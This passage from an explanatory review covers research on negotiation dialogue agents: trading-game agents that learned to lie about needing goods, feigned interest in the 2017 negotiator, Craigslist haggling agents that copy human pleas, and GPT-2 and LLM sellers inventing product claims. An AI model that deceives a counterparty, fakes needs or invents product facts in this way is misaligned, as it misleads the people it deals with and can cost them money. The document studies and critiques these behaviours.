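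It did this mostly by telling the truth. It said it needed rock 87,123 times and wheat 68,974 times, and it did need both. It falsely claimed to need sheep only 18 times. When it said it needed rock, the opponent held back its rocks and gave up other goods more easily. The agent could then collect the sheep that the opponent needed to win and trade some of them back for rocks.

The agent's mix of misleading truths and lies depended on the set-up. In *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents* (2014), a shorter paper on the same game, Efstathiou and Lemon changed the reward for a draw and some details of the learning method, and trained the agent for longer. This time it often told the lie about sheep, and it won 55.6% of its games, up from 49.2% without announcements.

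Reward training can also lead an agent to settle on a lie that doesn't help it win. In one experiment from the longer paper, the opponent had a chance of detecting each announcement as manipulation, and the agent lost the game if that happened. The agent still lied about sheep 19,435 times and won only 36.1% of its games, far fewer than the agent that couldn't make announcements. It had trained for only 350,000 games, and Efstathiou and Lemon expected it to improve with more training. Lewis and colleagues' agent trained for about 4,000 conversations, though it started from a model that could already negotiate.

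In these experiments the designers wrote the misleading lines and programmed the opponent to believe them, so the agent only had to discover when to use the lines. The demands made by Lewis and colleagues' agents came from the transcripts, and the simulated partner learned how to respond from the same transcripts.

Later versions of the trading game came closer to feigned interest. In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2015) made every trading proposal affect what the opponent believed about the agent. A dishonest agent could now mislead the opponent by asking for goods it didn't need, without making special announcements.

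The following year, in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies*, Efstathiou and Lemon tested such an agent in the four-player board game Catan. Its three opponents based their trading proposals on a corpus of human games. The agent won 35.8% of the time, compared with 25% for an average player, and Efstathiou and Lemon took this as evidence that the opponents could be manipulated. But an agent that only asked for what it needed won 36.3% against the same opponents, so the dishonesty gave no visible advantage.

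### Did the agent have a deceptive plan?

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead others, lists the 2017 agent as an example. It says the agent "learned to misrepresent" its preferences, and calls feigning interest and then pretending to compromise the agent's "deceptive plan". Lewis and colleagues' own description is similar.

Rollouts look ahead to the final deal, so "plan" fits them better than it fits REINFORCE, which does nothing during a conversation. But the agent discards its simulations after each message and drafts ten new candidates on its next turn, so it didn't carry an intention to give up the books between turns.

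Lewis and colleagues also write that deceit requires forming hypotheses about the other agent's beliefs. Their network predicts the other side's words, but they offer no evidence that it represents beliefs. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn to deceive by trial and error from agents that target another agent's reasoning. It places the Go program AlphaGo in the first group because AlphaGo simulates its opponent's moves without explicitly modeling the opponent. Lewis and colleagues' 2017 negotiator seems to belong in that group too.

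Park and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. The definition also applies whether or not the system copied the behavior from people, and Park and colleagues count repeating human falsehoods as a form of deception.

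Even so, their definition requires a regular pattern and a tendency to create false beliefs. Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest, but don't say how many, or how often an agent without reward training did the same. They also give no evidence of what people thought the agent wanted. The worker who accepted the second offer may have believed the agent was giving up something it valued, or may just have decided 6 points was enough.

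## Haggling over Craigslist goods with a model of dialogue acts

In the 2017 agents, a single network chose both the move and the words, which is one reason their feigned interest is hard to trace to a source. In 2018, He and colleagues built a haggling agent that first chooses a move, in the form of a dialogue act, and then looks for a sentence that people had used to make that move. Reward training can change the agent's moves but not its stock of sentences, so a person wrote any plea it sends about a tight budget.

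### The corpus

He et al. collected 1,402 advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from the San Francisco Bay Area section of Craigslist, a classified ads website. They made three scenarios from each, setting the buyer's target price at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price. Mechanical Turk workers played the buyers and sellers and produced 6,682 dialogues, averaging 9.2 turns of 15.5 words. That is about 140 words per dialogue, compared with about 50 in the item-dividing game.

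Both players saw the description, any photos and the listing price, but only the buyer saw the target. Either player could make a formal offer at any time, for the other to accept or reject, and either could quit. The seller apparently had no secret minimum. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains*, which documents a public copy of the corpus, includes a field for each player's "Bottomline", but in the sample record it is "None" for both. Surplus can't be measured without reservation prices, so the researchers had to make up a scale for scoring the deals.

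They encouraged workers to embellish the goods and to bargain over extras such as delivery. Their paper lists five kinds of language that resulted:

| Tactic | Example from the corpus |
|---|---|
| Embellishment | A television "works like a champ" |
| Side offer | The buyer will agree if the seller throws in "a couple of movies" |
| Appeal to sympathy | The buyer can't pay much and wants the item for a mother who "is very sick" |
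| Cheap talk | The item is for the buyer's daughter, who needs it for work because "she delivers lemonade" |
| World knowledge | The seller can't go that low "for a Beemer 5 series in this condition" |

The paper doesn't report how common each tactic was. Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, labelled 800 of the dialogues by hand and found appeals to sympathy in 4.66% of buyers' messages and 0.34% of sellers', or about one such appeal for every three or four dialogues.

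The workers who wrote these dialogues didn't own the things they were selling. Two published dialogues concern the same television, listed at $275. According to the listing, it was about ten years old, had a new lamp, and worked and looked like new. In the paper's dialogue, the seller adds that it has no scratches or problems, and agrees to sell and deliver it for $225. In the other, on Stanford NLP's *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents* page, the seller claims to have "barely used it", includes a DVD player and gets $260.

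Researchers still use the corpus. *UP-NRPA* (2026) tests a planning method for language models on 188 of its dialogues. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) argues that this and similar datasets lack the diversity and real-world complexity needed for a robust test.

### From a sentence to an act and back

The agent has three parts. A parser turns each incoming message into a dialogue act, a manager chooses the act to reply with, and a generator finds a sentence for it. Only the manager is a neural network.

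The parser is an ordered list of hand-written rules that check for prices and keywords, and it assigns the first act whose rule fits. A message with the first price in the conversation is a "propose", and one with a new price later is a "counter". A message with a word such as "okay" or "deal" is an "agree", unless it also contains a word such as "not". A message that starts with "what" or "do" is an "inquire", and the answer to it is an "inform". If no rule fits, the parser labels the message "unknown".

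These rules discard a lot of information. In the television dialogue, the seller turns down $150, asks for $245 and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The parser reduces all this to counter(price=245), so the manager never receives the delivery offer, which would take a real seller time and fuel to fulfill.

The manager is a sequence-to-sequence network in which one LSTM reads the other side's acts and a second writes the agent's own. The two pass their hidden state back and forth throughout the dialogue. The supervised version uses the usual likelihood training on acts instead of words, so it learns p(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁, c), the probability of the act at turn t given the earlier acts and the scenario, c. The network writes each act as a short sequence, first the kind of act and then the price. When it chooses between countering and accepting, a counter-offer is therefore a single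 option, however many prices or wordings it could have.

The generator works from a database of human replies. Each entry contains a reply, the message it answered and the acts of both, with blanks where the prices were. To find a sentence, the generator:

1. keeps the replies that have the chosen act and that answered a message with the same act as the one the agent has just received;
2. ranks them by how many words the old message shares with the new one, giving rare words more weight;
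3. draws one of the top candidates, favouring those that a simple model of word sequences rates as probable, and fills in the price.

If a buyer asks whether the television has scratches, the manager will probably choose "inform", and the generator will look for answers to similar questions. The ranking compares only the messages, not the listings, so the best match may come from someone selling a phone.

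### The television deal in numbers

Raw prices would make it hard for the manager to apply what it learned from cars to televisions. He and colleagues therefore rescaled them so that an agent's target is 1 and its bottom line is 0, and rounded the result to two decimal places. The buyer's bottom line is the listing price. The seller's target is the listing price, and the researchers set its bottom line at 0.7 times that, or $192.50 for the television. The buyer's target was $192, so a price p becomes

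- (275 − p) / (275 − 192) for the buyer
- (p − 192.5) / (275 − 192.5) for the seller

| Move | Price | Buyer's scale | Seller's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $275 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Buyer's first proposal | $150 | 1.51 | −0.52 |
| Seller's counter-offer | $245 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Buyer's counter-offer, which the seller accepts | $225 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

An offer of $22,500 for a car listed at $27,500 would get almost the same two numbers as the television's final price of $225, if the buyer's target were again 0.7 times the listing price. Changing the buyer's target changes only the buyer's number. If the television buyer's target were half the listing price, $225 would be 0.36 on the buyer's scale. If it were 0.9 times the listing price, $225 would be 1.82, far better for the buyer than the target.

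For scoring, the researchers used a different scale, called utility, which is 0 for both sides at the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. For the television, the midpoint is $233.50. The buyer's utility is 1 at $192 and −1 at $275, and the seller's is the reverse. At $225 the buyer's utility is

(233.5 − 225) / (233.5 − 192) = 8.5 / 41.5 ≈ 0.20

and the seller's is −0.20. The buyer therefore did slightly better than an even split, and also got free delivery, which utility leaves out. The seller had no way of knowing where the midpoint was, because it depends on the buyer's private target.

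### How the imitators haggled with people

He et al. paired Mechanical Turk workers at random with one of their agents or another worker. The workers then rated their partners from 1 to 5 for "reasonable human behavior". The table gives the results for people and for the three agents that had no reward training.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement | Messages per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
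| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Imitation of words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Imitation of acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Imitation of acts, with price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |

For a buyer of the television, the word-based agent's utility of −0.32 would mean paying about $247, people's average of −0.07 about $236, and the act-based agent's 0.06 about $231.

The act-based agent was closer to people in utility and agreement, while the word-based agent was closer only in dialogue length. Their human-likeness ratings did not differ significantly. At one point the paper's text describes the word-based agent as closer in both utility and length, but the reported utility figures don't fit this, and the caption to the results favours the act-based agent.

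The comparison bears on why the 2017 model conceded so readily. Both haggling agents learned from the same transcripts, but only the word-based one was much softer than people. He and colleagues suggest that it agreed quickly because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are common in the transcripts. Soft transcripts alone would not explain the gap between the two agents. (The agents also differed in how they handled prices and found their sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of choosing an act first.)

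Two conversations about a fitness tracker listed at $60 show the difference. The word-based agent, as the buyer, offered $52 "if you come pick it up", although the buyer normally collects the item. The seller pointed out that they were the one selling and offered to deliver it for $60, and the agent agreed. The act-based agent opened at $36, countered the seller's $50 with $49, and bought the tracker at that price.

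Using dialogue acts didn't make the agent seem more human in every task. He and colleagues also tested both kinds of agent on the item-dividing game from 2017. Against people, the act-based agent averaged 5.2 points and the word-based agent 4.7, but people rated the act-based agent less human-like, at 3.2 compared with 3.8.

The agent with price rules was rated the most human-like of the haggling agents, even though its pricing didn't come from the transcripts. A simple statistical model learned from people's act sequences predicts the next type of move, and hand-written rules set the price. When the agent makes a counter-offer, it splits the difference between the two current proposals. It rejects any offer worse than its bottom line and accepts any other. If it had offered $150 for the television and the seller had asked for $245, it would counter with $197.50. If the seller then came down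 to $225, it would offer $211.25. Raters may have liked the steady concessions, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Training the acts for reward

He and colleagues then trained both supervised models further on 5,000 simulated dialogues, rewarding separate versions for utility, fairness (a small difference between the two sides' utilities) and length (the number of messages). A failed negotiation earned −1. For a buyer of the television, that is the same as paying the full $275 listing price, so the reward gave it no reason to prefer that deal to no deal.

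With people, both versions trained for utility averaged 1.00, which means they closed deals at their own target price. But they closed few of them. The word-based agent reached agreement in 31% of its dialogues and the act-based agent in 22%. (He and colleagues put the stubbornness of the act-based agent down to practice against a simulated partner that gave in more easily than people do.)

The average of 1.00 must leave out failed negotiations, since each would count as −1. The averages in the next table are calculated from the published figures and include failed negotiations in two ways. One counts each failure as −1, as in training, and the other counts it as 0, as if the negotiator could go to another buyer or seller and expect an even split.

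| Negotiator | Failure counts as −1 | Failure counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Imitation of words | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| Imitation of acts | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Imitation of acts, with price rules | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Words, trained for utility | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Acts, trained for utility | −0.56 | 0.22 |

If failed negotiations count as −1, reward training made the word-based agent somewhat better at negotiating with people and the act-based agent much worse. If they count as 0, the two reward-trained agents score highest. A seller with ten interested buyers can lose most of them and still make a sale, but someone who has to move out on Friday can't risk losing buyers, so neither agent is better in general.

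The other two rewards, for fairness and length, didn't work as intended with people. The act-based imitator, which had no reward training, had an average utility gap of 0.12 between the two sides, while the agents trained for fairness had gaps of 0.56 (act-based) and 1.24 (word-based). The imitator also exchanged more messages than the agents trained for length, 14.0 compared with 11.8 and 13.8.

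*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) later tested the act-based agent trained for utility by having it sell to five simulated buyers. Two paid the full listing price every time. The other three bought in 0%, 1% and 11% of negotiations. A seller agent that does not lower its price can therefore score very well or very badly depending on the buyer.

Dialogue acts helped most with the agents' language. Reward training reduced the word-based agents to a few stock sentences. The three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of all messages in the version trained for utility and 100% in the other two versions. The utility version almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then gave its target price. As a buyer, the length version kept telling the seller that the tracker was "in good condition condition". After reward training, the act-based agents scored between 2.8 and 3.0 for human-likeness,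 compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the word-based ones.

The effect of reward training is also easier to see in an act-based agent. The one trained for length learned to ask questions, which made up 42.4% of its messages as a buyer, compared with 30.2% for the other models. Reward training changed how often it asked questions, but people had written every question it asked.

### Borrowed pleas and product claims

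In the fitness tracker conversation, the act-based buyer wrote "i really need one", though the program had no use for a fitness tracker. The worker who first typed those words was playing a buyer, and the other worker knew it was a game, so it hardly mattered whether the need was real. If a bot sends the same sentence in a real sale, it makes a false statement to someone who may lower the price because of it. The same is true of the line about the sick mother, if the generator ever retrieves it.

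This is an inference from how the generator works. He and colleagues didn't count false statements, and their human testers were also playing a role, so the experiment could not show anyone losing money because of a plea copied from a human dialogue.

The closest measurement comes from corpora other than the Craigslist dialogues. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) took about 100 lines from each of nine dialogue sources and asked crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully say them. The majority judged about 30% of lines from casual chat between crowd workers to be impossible for a machine, compared with about 10% of the persuaders' lines in a corpus where one person persuades another to give to charity. If the rate for the Craigslist dialogues were also 10%, and each message carried the same independent risk, an agent that sent seven messages per conversation would make at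 least one such statement in about 52% of its conversations (1 − 0.9⁷).

That measure misses ordinary product claims. A machine can truthfully say that a television has no scratches, but only if the television has none. Other lines may be fine when an agent bargains for a human client. For example, "I can pick it up" is close enough to the truth if the client is willing to drive over. The generator cannot check either kind of statement.

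Sometimes the borrowed sentence is too obviously wrong to mislead anyone. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the act-based agent was offering a flat for rent. When a person asked about the next viewing, it replied with a garbled remark about the location. Asked how much the utilities cost per month, it answered "yes they are". A borrowed sentence that seems to fit the question could do more harm, because a buyer would have no reason to doubt a fluent answer taken from someone else's sale.

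Generating new sentences doesn't solve this. Verma and colleagues' own agent uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on the Craigslist dialogues. A second network scores the candidate replies by the price they are likely to bring. In one conversation the agent was selling an iPhone 5S. According to the listing, the phone was in great condition, with no scratches, and the owner had upgraded to a newer one. The agent added details that weren't in the listing, telling the buyer that the phone came with a charger, was a month old and had been bought "brand new from Apple store".

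Verma and colleagues point out that the agent's reward gives it no reason to be truthful, but copying human sellers may be enough to explain its false claim. Workers who played sellers often had to answer questions that the listing didn't cover, and the one who claimed to have "barely used" the television made up that history. The same GPT-2 model without the scoring network also told a prospective tenant, contrary to the listing, that the rent included utilities.

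Current language models mislead in negotiations even without fine-tuning on haggling transcripts. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries and household goods. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own. An automatic judge rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, where 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true. Agents trained further for profit got better deals and became less honest.

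Reward training can't make He and colleagues' act-based agent less honest in quite this way. The manager chooses an act such as "inform" or "counter", and the same act covers honest and dishonest sentences. Reward training may lead the agent to answer more questions, but it can't teach the generator to prefer false answers to true ones, or the reverse. How often the agent makes a false claim therefore depends largely on what the workers wrote.

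### What acts let a designer control

A designer can read the agent's acts as a log of the negotiation and can change its pricing without retraining anything, for example by using the split-the-difference rule or setting a firm lower limit for a seller. The agent will keep to that limit however persuasive the buyer is, as long as the parser reads the price correctly.

This control covers the price but not the rest of the sentence. If the manager chooses counter(price=245), the generator may still retrieve a sentence that promises free delivery. The act has no field for delivery, so the designer would have to catch that promise some other way.

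Because the database holds a finite number of sentences, a designer could delete the pleas and allow a product claim only where the listing supports it, which isn't possible with a word-by-word model. He and colleagues don't report doing this. Someone would first have to label the sentences by tactic as well as by act, as later researchers did for part of the corpus. Hugging Face's documentation also states that the workers embellished, but its sections on bias, social impact and other limitations are empty.

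Deleting sentences would also leave the generator with fewer good matches and probably produce more replies like "yes they are". Buyers would still ask how old the battery is or why the owner is selling. When the listing has no answer, an honest agent would have to say it doesn't know and offer to ask the owner. The database may contain few such replies, because workers could invent an answer instead.

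## Predicting the next tactic as well as the next move

Dialogue acts leave out tactics, such as apologizing for a demand or softening it by offering delivery. From 2019, researchers labelled human dialogues for tactics and trained models to predict the next tactic as well as the next move. One of these models sold goods at higher prices than simpler versions, but models that predicted human tactics better did not always get better deals.

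### Labelling the tactics

In *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2019) drew 15 seller tactics from negotiation research and looked for them in the Craigslist dialogues.

| Purpose | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on interests | Describe the product, rephrase the listing, embellish, address the buyer's concerns, state one's own interests | "I'd like to sell it asap" |
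| Find options that suit both sides | Propose a price, let the buyer propose first, make side offers, hedge | "I can deliver it for you" |
| Build trust | Be polite, build rapport, talk informally | "My kid really liked this bike, but he outgrew it" |
| Insist on a position | Show dominance, express negative sentiment, use words of certainty | "It has always had a screen protector" |

The researchers labelled 200 dialogues by hand and trained classifiers to recognize six of the 15 tactics, such as embellishing and proposing a price. For the other nine, a program applies simple rules, most of which match particular words. To detect rapport, for example, it counts first-person pronouns and mentions of family and friends.

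In *DialoGraph* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021), the first-person singular is by far the most common marker of rapport. Its count across the 5,383 training conversations is 26,121, compared with 201 for family and 149 for friends. Because "I can't go that low" contains "I", it counts towards rapport, and a model that predicts this tactic well may mostly be predicting that word.

For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 dialogues in which one crowd worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. They labelled 300 of them, sentence by sentence, with ten tactics. Three are kinds of question, such as asking whether the other person has given to charity before. The other seven are appeals, including appeals to logic and emotion, personal stories and "self-modeling", where the persuader promises to donate too. The researchers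 had given the persuaders tips and example sentences, so the transcripts partly reflect that advice.

### The campsite negotiations

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) goes back to dividing items, but uses items that people could argue about. Its corpus contains 1,030 dialogues between pairs of "campsite neighbors" who split three packages each of food, water and firewood. For each player, a program randomly assigned the three items values of 5, 4 and 3 points a package. Players earned $2 plus 8.33 cents a point, so they had more reason to bargain than the workers in the 2017 game. If either player walked away, which happened in only 36 dialogues, both received the equivalent of 5 points.

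Before negotiating, players watched a video that advised them to open high and give personal reasons for their requests. They then prepared reasons to fit the priorities the program had given them. One player wanted firewood because of arthritis, and another needed food for two teenage sons. These personal details may have been true.

Three annotators labelled the 4,615 messages in 396 of the dialogues for nine tactics. The table shows how the use of seven of these tactics correlated with the results. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. Correlations of at least 0.08, positive or negative, are statistically significant here.

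| Tactic and example | Messages | User's points | Partner's points | User's satisfaction | Partner's liking for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk: "Hello, how are you today?" | 1,054 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Saying one doesn't need an item: "We have plenty of water to spare" | 196 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Asking about preferences: "What supplies do you prefer to take the most of?" | 377 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
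| Playing down the partner's need: "Do you have help carrying all that extra firewood?" | 131 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Appealing to fairness: "That would leave me with no water" | 439 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Pleading one's own need: "I can't take cold" | 964 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Pleading someone else's need: "we got kids on this trip" | 409 | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

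The remaining two tactics are empathy (254 messages) and coordination (579 messages), which includes suggesting a trade that helps both sides. Chawla and colleagues left both out of the analysis because the annotators often disagreed about them.

No tactic correlated significantly with a higher score for the person who used it. Small talk correlated with greater satisfaction and liking, while appeals to fairness correlated with less of both and with slightly lower scores. All of these correlations are weak. The strongest in the table, −0.18, accounts for about 3% of the variation in liking.

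Points and satisfaction have only a moderate correlation of 0.38. Some players were satisfied with poor scores because they found their partner's reasons convincing. An agent doesn't need food or firewood, but if it copied such reasons, it could also leave people satisfied with a bad deal.

### Why these correlations don't show what works

People choose tactics in response to how the negotiation is going, so a tactic that helps could still correlate with lower scores in the transcripts. Suppose 50 players get a good offer early and finish with 20 points. Another 50 get an offer worth 14, complain that it is unfair and finish with 16. Complaining gains each of them 2 points, but they still score 4 points less on average than the players who didn't complain.

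A positive correlation can mislead too. In the charity dialogues, the only tactic significantly correlated with donating was explaining how to donate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made donating easier, but also that people who already intended to give may have asked how to do it. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the tactics has any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

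The two sides also influence each other. In the campsite dialogues, the amount of small talk by one player correlated at 0.77 with the amount by the other, so it's hard to say whose friendliness mattered, or whether two friendly people happened to meet. Chawla and colleagues found that the patterns remained when they took into account how far the two players wanted the same items. That rules out one alternative explanation, but not the effect of a bad early offer. To find out whether a tactic works, researchers would have to tell a random half of negotiators to use it.

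### FeHED, a model that tracks acts and tactics

Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, used the 15 tactics to build a selling agent called FeHED. They trained it on the Craigslist dialogues. To reply to a buyer, it goes through these steps:

1. Rules assign a dialogue act to the latest message, and the tactic detectors list its tactics.
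2. A GRU reads the words of the message and encodes them as a vector.
3. Two finite-state transducers, one for acts and one for tactics, each add a list of probabilities to that vector.
4. A second GRU reads the combined vectors for all messages so far and summarizes the dialogue in a new vector, h.
5. A predictor estimates which of the 15 tactics the next message should contain.
6. A third GRU, the decoder, writes the reply word by word, using h and the predicted tactics.

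A message can contain several tactics, so the predictor makes 15 separate yes-or-no estimates. For tactic j, it calculates

pⱼ = σ(Wⱼh + bⱼ)

where Wⱼ and bⱼ are learned numbers and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The model learns to predict tactics and write replies at the same time, by lowering a joint loss:

L = L_words + α L_tactics + β M

L_words is the usual likelihood loss for the words of the human seller's reply. L_tactics is the same kind of loss for the tactics in that reply:

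L_tactics = − Σ log pⱼ (tactics the seller used) − Σ log(1 − pⱼ) (tactics the seller didn't use)

M penalizes generated replies that omit predicted tactics, which pushes the decoder to follow the predictor. The published formula appears to count the tactics that are present, but the explanation beside it describes a penalty for missing ones. The constants α and β weight the second and third terms.

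### How a transducer keeps track of a conversation

A finite-state transducer is always in one of a small number of states. Each new label, such as "propose a price", moves it to a state, and each state has a fixed list of probabilities for the next label. The transducer begins training with a single state, so its predictions are the same at every point in every conversation. The training program then splits states one at a time, choosing the split that makes the next label most predictable. The designers decide how many states to allow.

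In one published conversation, FeHED is selling a tire kit for $40 and a buyer offers $30. The transducer moves to a state that gives "propose a price" a probability of 0.51 and "agree" 0.11. FeHED answers that it can't go that low and suggests $38.40. The version without transducers answers the same offer with "I can do that."

A designer can read those two probabilities and see why a counter-offer was likely. The hidden state of a recurrent network is much harder to interpret. In FeHED's GRUs, it is 300 numbers that change with every input and have no individual meaning. But a hidden state can preserve more detail. If a first offer and a fourth offer lead to the same transducer state, the transducer predicts the same continuation for both, while a recurrent network can learn to treat them differently. FeHED combines the two methods by having its second GRU read the transducers' output for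 every message so far.

### Better predictions and uneven prices

Zhou and colleagues compared FeHED with versions that lacked some of its parts. They measured how often each version predicted the human seller's next tactics, then asked 50 crowd workers to play buyers and bargain with the agents.

| Version | Tactic accuracy | Tactic F1 | Sale price with human buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FeHED | 61.9 | 22.8 | 0.84 |
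| Without the transducer for acts | 49.2 | 20.8 | 0.70 |
| Without the transducer for tactics | 46.7 | 20.2 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent tracker instead of transducers | 57.2 | 15.5 | 0.49 |
| No tracking of acts or tactics | 38.4 | 15.6 | 0.62 |

F1 is a score that combines how many of the predicted tactics were right with how many of the tactics actually used the model found. It was low for every version, which Zhou and colleagues put down to rare tactics. (The last version doesn't normally predict tactics, so they retrained it to do so for this comparison.)

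They call the sale price "normalized" without giving the formula. If it is the ratio used in the earlier work on seller tactics, 0 means the buyer's target and 1 the listing price:

r = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listing price − buyer's target)

The television from the previous section was listed at $275, and the buyer's target was $192. The full model's 0.84 would mean a price of about $262, compared with about $233 for the recurrent version and about $243 for the version with no tracking.

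The recurrent version predicted tactics far more accurately than the version with no tracking, but sold for less. The full model did best on both measures, though Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of its negotiations ended in a deal. A high average price can go with many lost sales, as it did for the agents trained for utility in the previous section.

The gains largely disappeared when Zhou and colleagues applied FeHED to the charity dialogues. The full model predicted the persuader's next tactics with an accuracy of 0.80, which didn't change when both transducers were removed. The recurrent version and the version with no tracking both scored 0.77. F1 was 18.2 for the full model and 17.9 for the recurrent version. Zhou and colleagues take these results to confirm that the method works beyond bargaining, but the differences are tiny and the test set had only 60 dialogues. They trained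 on 180 labelled dialogues, compared with 5,383 for haggling, and didn't test whether the persuasion agent could get anyone to donate.

### DialoGraph reverses the ranking

Joshi and colleagues replaced the transducers with a graph. Each tactic in each message is a node linked to every tactic in later messages, and the network learns how much weight to give each link. They also used the same newer text encoder, BERT, in all the models they compared.

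In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the recurrent version predicted tactics better than FeHED. Its F1, averaged equally over all tactics, was 23.2, compared with 17.6 for FeHED and 26.1 for DialoGraph. This contradicts the 2019 finding that transducers track tactics better than a recurrent network. Joshi and colleagues used different labels and gave rare tactics more weight in training, which may explain the reversal. Zhou helped them with the FeHED model, so a simple mistake in rebuilding it seems less likely.

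With human buyers, DialoGraph averaged a price ratio of 0.49, FeHED 0.25, the version with no tracking −2.13, and the recurrent version −3.68. These averages come from only about 20 conversations per model, and the ratio varies widely when the buyer's target is close to the listing price. For the $40 tire kit with a target of $36, a sale at $30 gives −1.5, but with a target of $20 the same sale would give 0.5. A few conversations with targets close to the listing price could therefore decide the ranking. Even so, the recurrent version again had a lower average price ratio than the version with no tracking.

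DialoGraph's actions also did not always match its words. In one conversation about the kit, the buyer refused to go above $36. The agent replied "I can do that" and then entered a formal offer of $37.20.

### What counts as a correct prediction

All these models learn to predict which tactics a human seller used next. As with words and acts, the loss does not depend on whether a tactic helped the seller.

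Another of FeHED's conversations about the tire kit shows how a plausible tactic can leave the seller worse off. The buyer offered $30 and said they could pick up the kit. FeHED asked for $37.60 and promised to deliver it anyway. The recurrent version asked for the same price without delivery, which is a better offer for the seller. Zhou and colleagues present FeHED's answer as the better one because it responds to the buyer's tactic.

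DialoGraph's loss also has a term that trains the model to predict which of five price ranges the sale will end in. This term doesn't reward high prices, so correctly predicting a poor deal lowers the loss just as much as correctly predicting a good one.

The extra weight that Joshi and colleagues gave rare tactics also means that the model doesn't aim to match how often people use them. They multiplied the loss for each use of a tactic by the number of messages without it, divided by the number with it. Suppose sellers mention family in 2% of messages overall, but in 4% at a certain point in the conversation. The weight is 98/2 = 49, and the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of

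(49 × 0.04) / (49 × 0.04 + 0.96) ≈ 0.67

The model predicts a tactic when its score is above 0.5, so it would predict a family mention at a point where only one seller in 25 makes one. In general, the ideal predictor under this loss picks every tactic that is more likely than usual. The decoder still learns from human wording, so the reply may not mention family.

The loss doesn't measure honesty either. A seller who says their child outgrew the bike gets the same tactic label whether or not it's true. In the charity dialogues, "I will match your donation" is a typical line of self-modeling, but only 42% of the persuaders donated. A model trained on these dialogues can learn to make the same promise without having any money to give. Chawla and colleagues warn that emotional manipulation, deception and misrepresentation may carry over from human negotiations into systems trained on them. None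 of these experiments measured how often that happens.

### A coach for human sellers

The 15 tactics were first used in a coach that Zhou and colleagues built, which reads a negotiation between two people and advises the seller before each reply. Its first component predicts what human sellers would do next, much as FeHED does. Zhou and colleagues note that these predictions can be poor advice because they "only model human behaviors", so the coach has a second component that selects among the predicted tactics.

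The selector is a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted counts of each side's tactics and converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained it to tell the 22% of negotiations with the highest price ratios from the 22% with the lowest. It got 83% of test cases right. The coach evaluates a tactic by adding one to its count, and recommends it if the predicted chance of a high price rises.

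In a model of this kind, a higher count always raises the prediction if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The selector therefore amounts to a fixed list of approved tactics for each of two stages, before and after the first price proposal. The weight for informal talk falls from 0.39 in the first stage to −0.39 in the second, while the weight for side offers rises from −0.27 to 1.11 and the weight for negative sentiment from −0.05 to 0.61. The rest of the coach's sensitivity to context comes from the component that imitates people.

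These weights are correlations too, but the researchers then tested the coach in new negotiations. They compared 100 dialogues with the coach, 100 in which sellers read a fixed list of tips, and 100 with no help.

| Help for the seller | Price ratio | Negotiations that reached a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 66% |
| Fixed tips | 0.19 | 51% |
| Coach | 0.35 | 83% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the rise from 0.22 to 0.35 as a 59% increase in profit. For the television, the same rise would increase the price from about $210 to $221, or 5%. The coach's benefit is more credible than the correlations, but the three conditions ran as separate batches, so the workers in them may have differed. The researchers also dropped six dialogues in which sellers mostly ignored the advice.

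Coached sellers made more price proposals (1.93 per negotiation, compared with 1.32 without help) and nearly always combined a proposal with another tactic. This may be why the coach made them firmer without driving buyers away. Sellers given fixed tips did worse than those given no help, even though the tips recommended some of the same tactics, so knowing about the tactics was apparently not enough.

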